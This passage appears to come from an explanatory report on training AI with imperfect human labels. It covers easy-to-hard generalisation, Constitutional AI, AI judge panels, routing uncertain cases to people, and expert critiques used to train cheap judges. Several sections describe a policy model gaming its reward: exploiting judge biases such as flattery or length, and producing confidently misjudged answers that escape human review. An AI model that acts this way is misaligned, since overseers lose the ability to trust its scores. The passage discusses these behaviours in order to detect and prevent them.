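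When the researchers did this themselves, the best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, so its success wasn't limited to one dataset. A second method worked on mathematics but not on coding. A third, similar to Dawid and Skene's method, had recovered 0.78 of the gap, but when they tried it on a full-scale Anthropic model, it improved the model by only 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The researchers suspected that they hadn't drawn out the large model's own judgement well enough, so a better version might still work.

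### Training on the questions people can answer

A developer could also avoid wrong labels by training only on easy questions, which people can answer reliably, and counting on the model to generalise to hard ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) found that this often worked as well as training on hard questions. It could work better, since labels for hard questions cost more and contain more mistakes.

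Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, were less optimistic. They took six standard tests and estimated how hard each question was from the answers of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing:

P(model answers correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. The formula has the same form as Bradley–Terry, with the model and the question as the two players.

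The researchers sorted each test into ten groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time, and tested them on the other nine. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. On a test of general knowledge, models trained on the easiest tenth did well on other easy questions but quickly got worse on the hardest half. When the difference in difficulty was large enough, training sometimes made a model less accurate.

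One test had only 1,170 questions, or 117 per group, so some of the training sets were very small. But the pattern was broadly similar across models of different sizes and from two developers.

The two studies mostly measured different kinds of difficulty. Hase and colleagues mainly used human measures, such as the school grade a question was meant for. Kordi and colleagues found that such measures have little to do with what is hard for models. Human difficulty matters more to a developer who relies on non-experts, because it determines which labels are trustworthy. Training on easy labels may be enough for questions that are hard for people but easy for the model. Questions that are hard for both are more worrying.

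Training models on problems that people find easy doesn't guarantee that they will improve on hard ones. Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles, with the maximum rating set between 800 and 1,300. The models often improved on puzzles rated up to about 1,500, but on those rated 2,000 or more they did no better than before training, or slightly worse. The training labels were all correct, so the models' failure on the harder puzzles can't be explained by their copying errors in the labels.

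A developer can check whether a student has learned the task or its evaluators' opinions by testing it on questions that the evaluators get wrong and specialists get right. In the example with 60%, 72% and 80%, suppose that each of 100 questions has two options and the student keeps all 60 of the supervisor's right answers. It has therefore corrected 12 of the 40 errors and copied the other 28. If those 28 are mostly popular misconceptions, the student has learned what people believe. The wrong answers in this test should come from real people, since a small model's mistakes may be harder for the student to copy. Burns and colleagues suggested having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise the strongest models.

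### Ten principles instead of thousands of labels

Another way to use fewer human labels is to write down the rules and have a model apply them. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote roughly ten principles for avoiding harm and used them to train an Anthropic chatbot without human labels for harmfulness. RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of labels.

The researchers began with a model that had learned from human feedback to be helpful but not to avoid harm. They gave it requests that crowdworkers had written to provoke bad behaviour, such as one for help hacking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi. The model first recommended an app. They then told it to criticise its answer for being harmful or illegal and rewrite it. The new answer said that hacking the Wi-Fi would invade the neighbour's privacy and advised against it. They trained a fresh model on revised answers like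 this one.

In the second stage, the new model wrote pairs of answers, and an AI judge chose the answer in each pair that better fitted a principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and on human choices about helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning as usual. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting chatbot to earlier ones trained on human labels for harm.

The new chatbot's better results may not be due entirely to the AI judge. Crowdworkers who labelled the earlier data had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, so the earlier chatbots had learned to be evasive. For the new comparison, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which favoured the new chatbot.

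People still made many of the decisions. They chose the principles, wrote the provocative requests, judged helpfulness and compared the finished chatbots. Bai and colleagues admitted that they had picked the principles in a fairly ad hoc way and thought a wider group should choose them in future. Anybody can read ten principles and object to one, which is an advantage over tens of thousands of labels that nobody could read and make sense of as a whole. But a principle against dangerous advice doesn't specify which drug doses are dangerous. The judge has to supply that knowledge, and a non-expert who wrote the principle may be unable to tell whether the judge is right.

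More recent papers describe a similar division of work. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes the data behind a set of reward models. Its AI judges received almost the same guidelines as the human labellers, plus up to eight labelled examples. For more complex tasks, the developers added judges that could search the web. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan also proposed leaving most judgements to AI. These are descriptions of methods and plans, so we can't tell from them how much human labelling now goes into the leading chatbots.

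Using several AI judges doesn't necessarily make the result more reliable. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) warns that judges with different names or instructions may be nearly identical, in which case a second opinion adds little. It also cites evidence that AI judges are influenced by the length of an answer and by which answer comes first. Jha's finding that some AI judges agree with crowdworkers more often than with experts suggests that a panel of them could also repeat common errors.

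A developer can look for these weaknesses by giving the judge pairs of answers that differ only in something the principles treat as irrelevant. One answer might begin with a compliment, sound more certain, or repeat a point in different words. If the judge prefers that answer, the model being trained can earn reward by doing the same. The developer should repeat this test on answers written late in training, because by then the model may have found a weakness that nobody thought to test for at the start.

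### Deciding what a person should see

A developer can let a model judge the cases it is confident about and give the rest to people. Suppose a model judges 1,000 answers. It is confident about 800 and right on 95% of them, and unsure about 200 and right on 60%. Alone, it gets 880 right. If people who are right 85% of the time judge the 200 unsure cases instead, the total rises to 930, and people judge only a fifth of the answers. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking system combined people and AI in this way.

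The result depends on who judges the difficult cases. If laypeople are right on only 55% of them, the total falls to 870, and the developer has paid for labels that made the result worse. The cases that confuse a model may also need a specialist.

*The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system for labelling in online retail that sends each item to a model that answers at once, a model that reasons first, or a person. A company can start with a fixed budget for human review and use what it learns to improve the instructions and automate more. The system treats the human reviewers' answers as correct, although the paper acknowledges that reviewers can disagree or be inconsistent, especially when rules are subjective. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* mentions another method, by Jung and colleagues, that passes uncertain cases on and guarantees a chosen level of agreement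 with people, a guarantee that is useful only if those people are right.

In the example, the model is also confidently wrong about 40 answers, and no person ever sees them. If the policy being trained learns to give answers that the model confidently misjudges, it can produce more of them without triggering a review. To catch this, people also need to review a random sample of the confident cases, and the sample has to be fairly large. If 1% of those cases contain a particular mistake, a reviewer who can recognise it needs to look at about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once.

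### A few thousand critiques from an expert

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) looked for a way to apply expert judgement to far more outputs than an expert could read. They chose tasks that experts can judge, but only slowly, so their method addresses the time feedback takes rather than the problem of evaluators who can't tell what is good.

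An inexpensive AI judge scores the outputs during training. At intervals the expert critiques new outputs, and the researchers use the critiques to improve the judge before training continues. In some experiments they updated the judge whenever the expert's scores for the outputs had started to fall, and in others they followed a fixed schedule. As with the Atari players, feedback continues throughout training, but here the expert explains what is wrong instead of only picking the better one.

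The "expert" was another language model. Claude Opus 4.1 judged short stories by Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged plans for AI safety experiments by Claude Haiku 4.5. Each cheap judge started as a copy of the model in training. To set a ceiling, the researchers trained directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 of them. This raised the average score by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans.

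| How the cheap judge learned | Stories: share of the gain recovered | Plans: share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's instructions only | 8% | 39% |
| Written rubrics based on critiques | Up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer expert judgements | About 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
| Further training on critiques, smaller amounts | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
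| Further training on critiques, largest amount | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Rubrics took little effort but recovered only about a third of the gain, and for the plans they did no better than the original instructions. Training the judge on the critiques worked much better. The written comments were essential, because a judge trained only on the expert's scores stopped being a useful guide within 200 training steps of each update. A judge trained only on the comments did as well as one that also saw the scores, so a human expert could perhaps skip the scores.

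Ye and Benton used the expert's critiques to write instructions for the judge. They tried showing the expert the outputs on which the judge's scores varied most, or those on which the judge disagreed most with the expert, but neither method worked better than choosing outputs at random.

Even with these savings, people would still have a lot of work to do. The smallest training runs began with 3,000 critiques and needed 1,500 more at each update. If a person took 20 minutes to read and criticise a 1,000-word plan, the first 3,000 critiques would take 1,000 hours, or about half a year of full-time work. A human expert may also be harder to imitate than Claude Opus, particularly for Claude Haiku, which comes from the same company as Opus. The researchers tested only two tasks and ran each method once or twice.

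To check whether a model has learned to exploit the cheap judge, the researchers get fresh grades from the expert, about 100 at a time in the rubric experiments. If the judge's scores keep rising while the expert's fall, the model is exploiting the judge. The researchers also tried to predict the expert's scores from how well the two graders agreed, since in theory training should raise the expert's score as long as the judge tends to favour the same outputs. The fresh grades were still necessary because the predictions were too optimistic, and usually showed improvement even while the expert's scores were falling.

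However, grades from the same expert can't reveal the expert's own mistakes. If the expert gives high scores to elegant plans that wouldn't work, the judge will learn to do the same, and the model will appear to have recovered 100% of the gain. Detecting the error would require running a sample of the planned experiments. Short stories can't be tested this way, so the nearest substitute is a panel of readers who had no part in the training.
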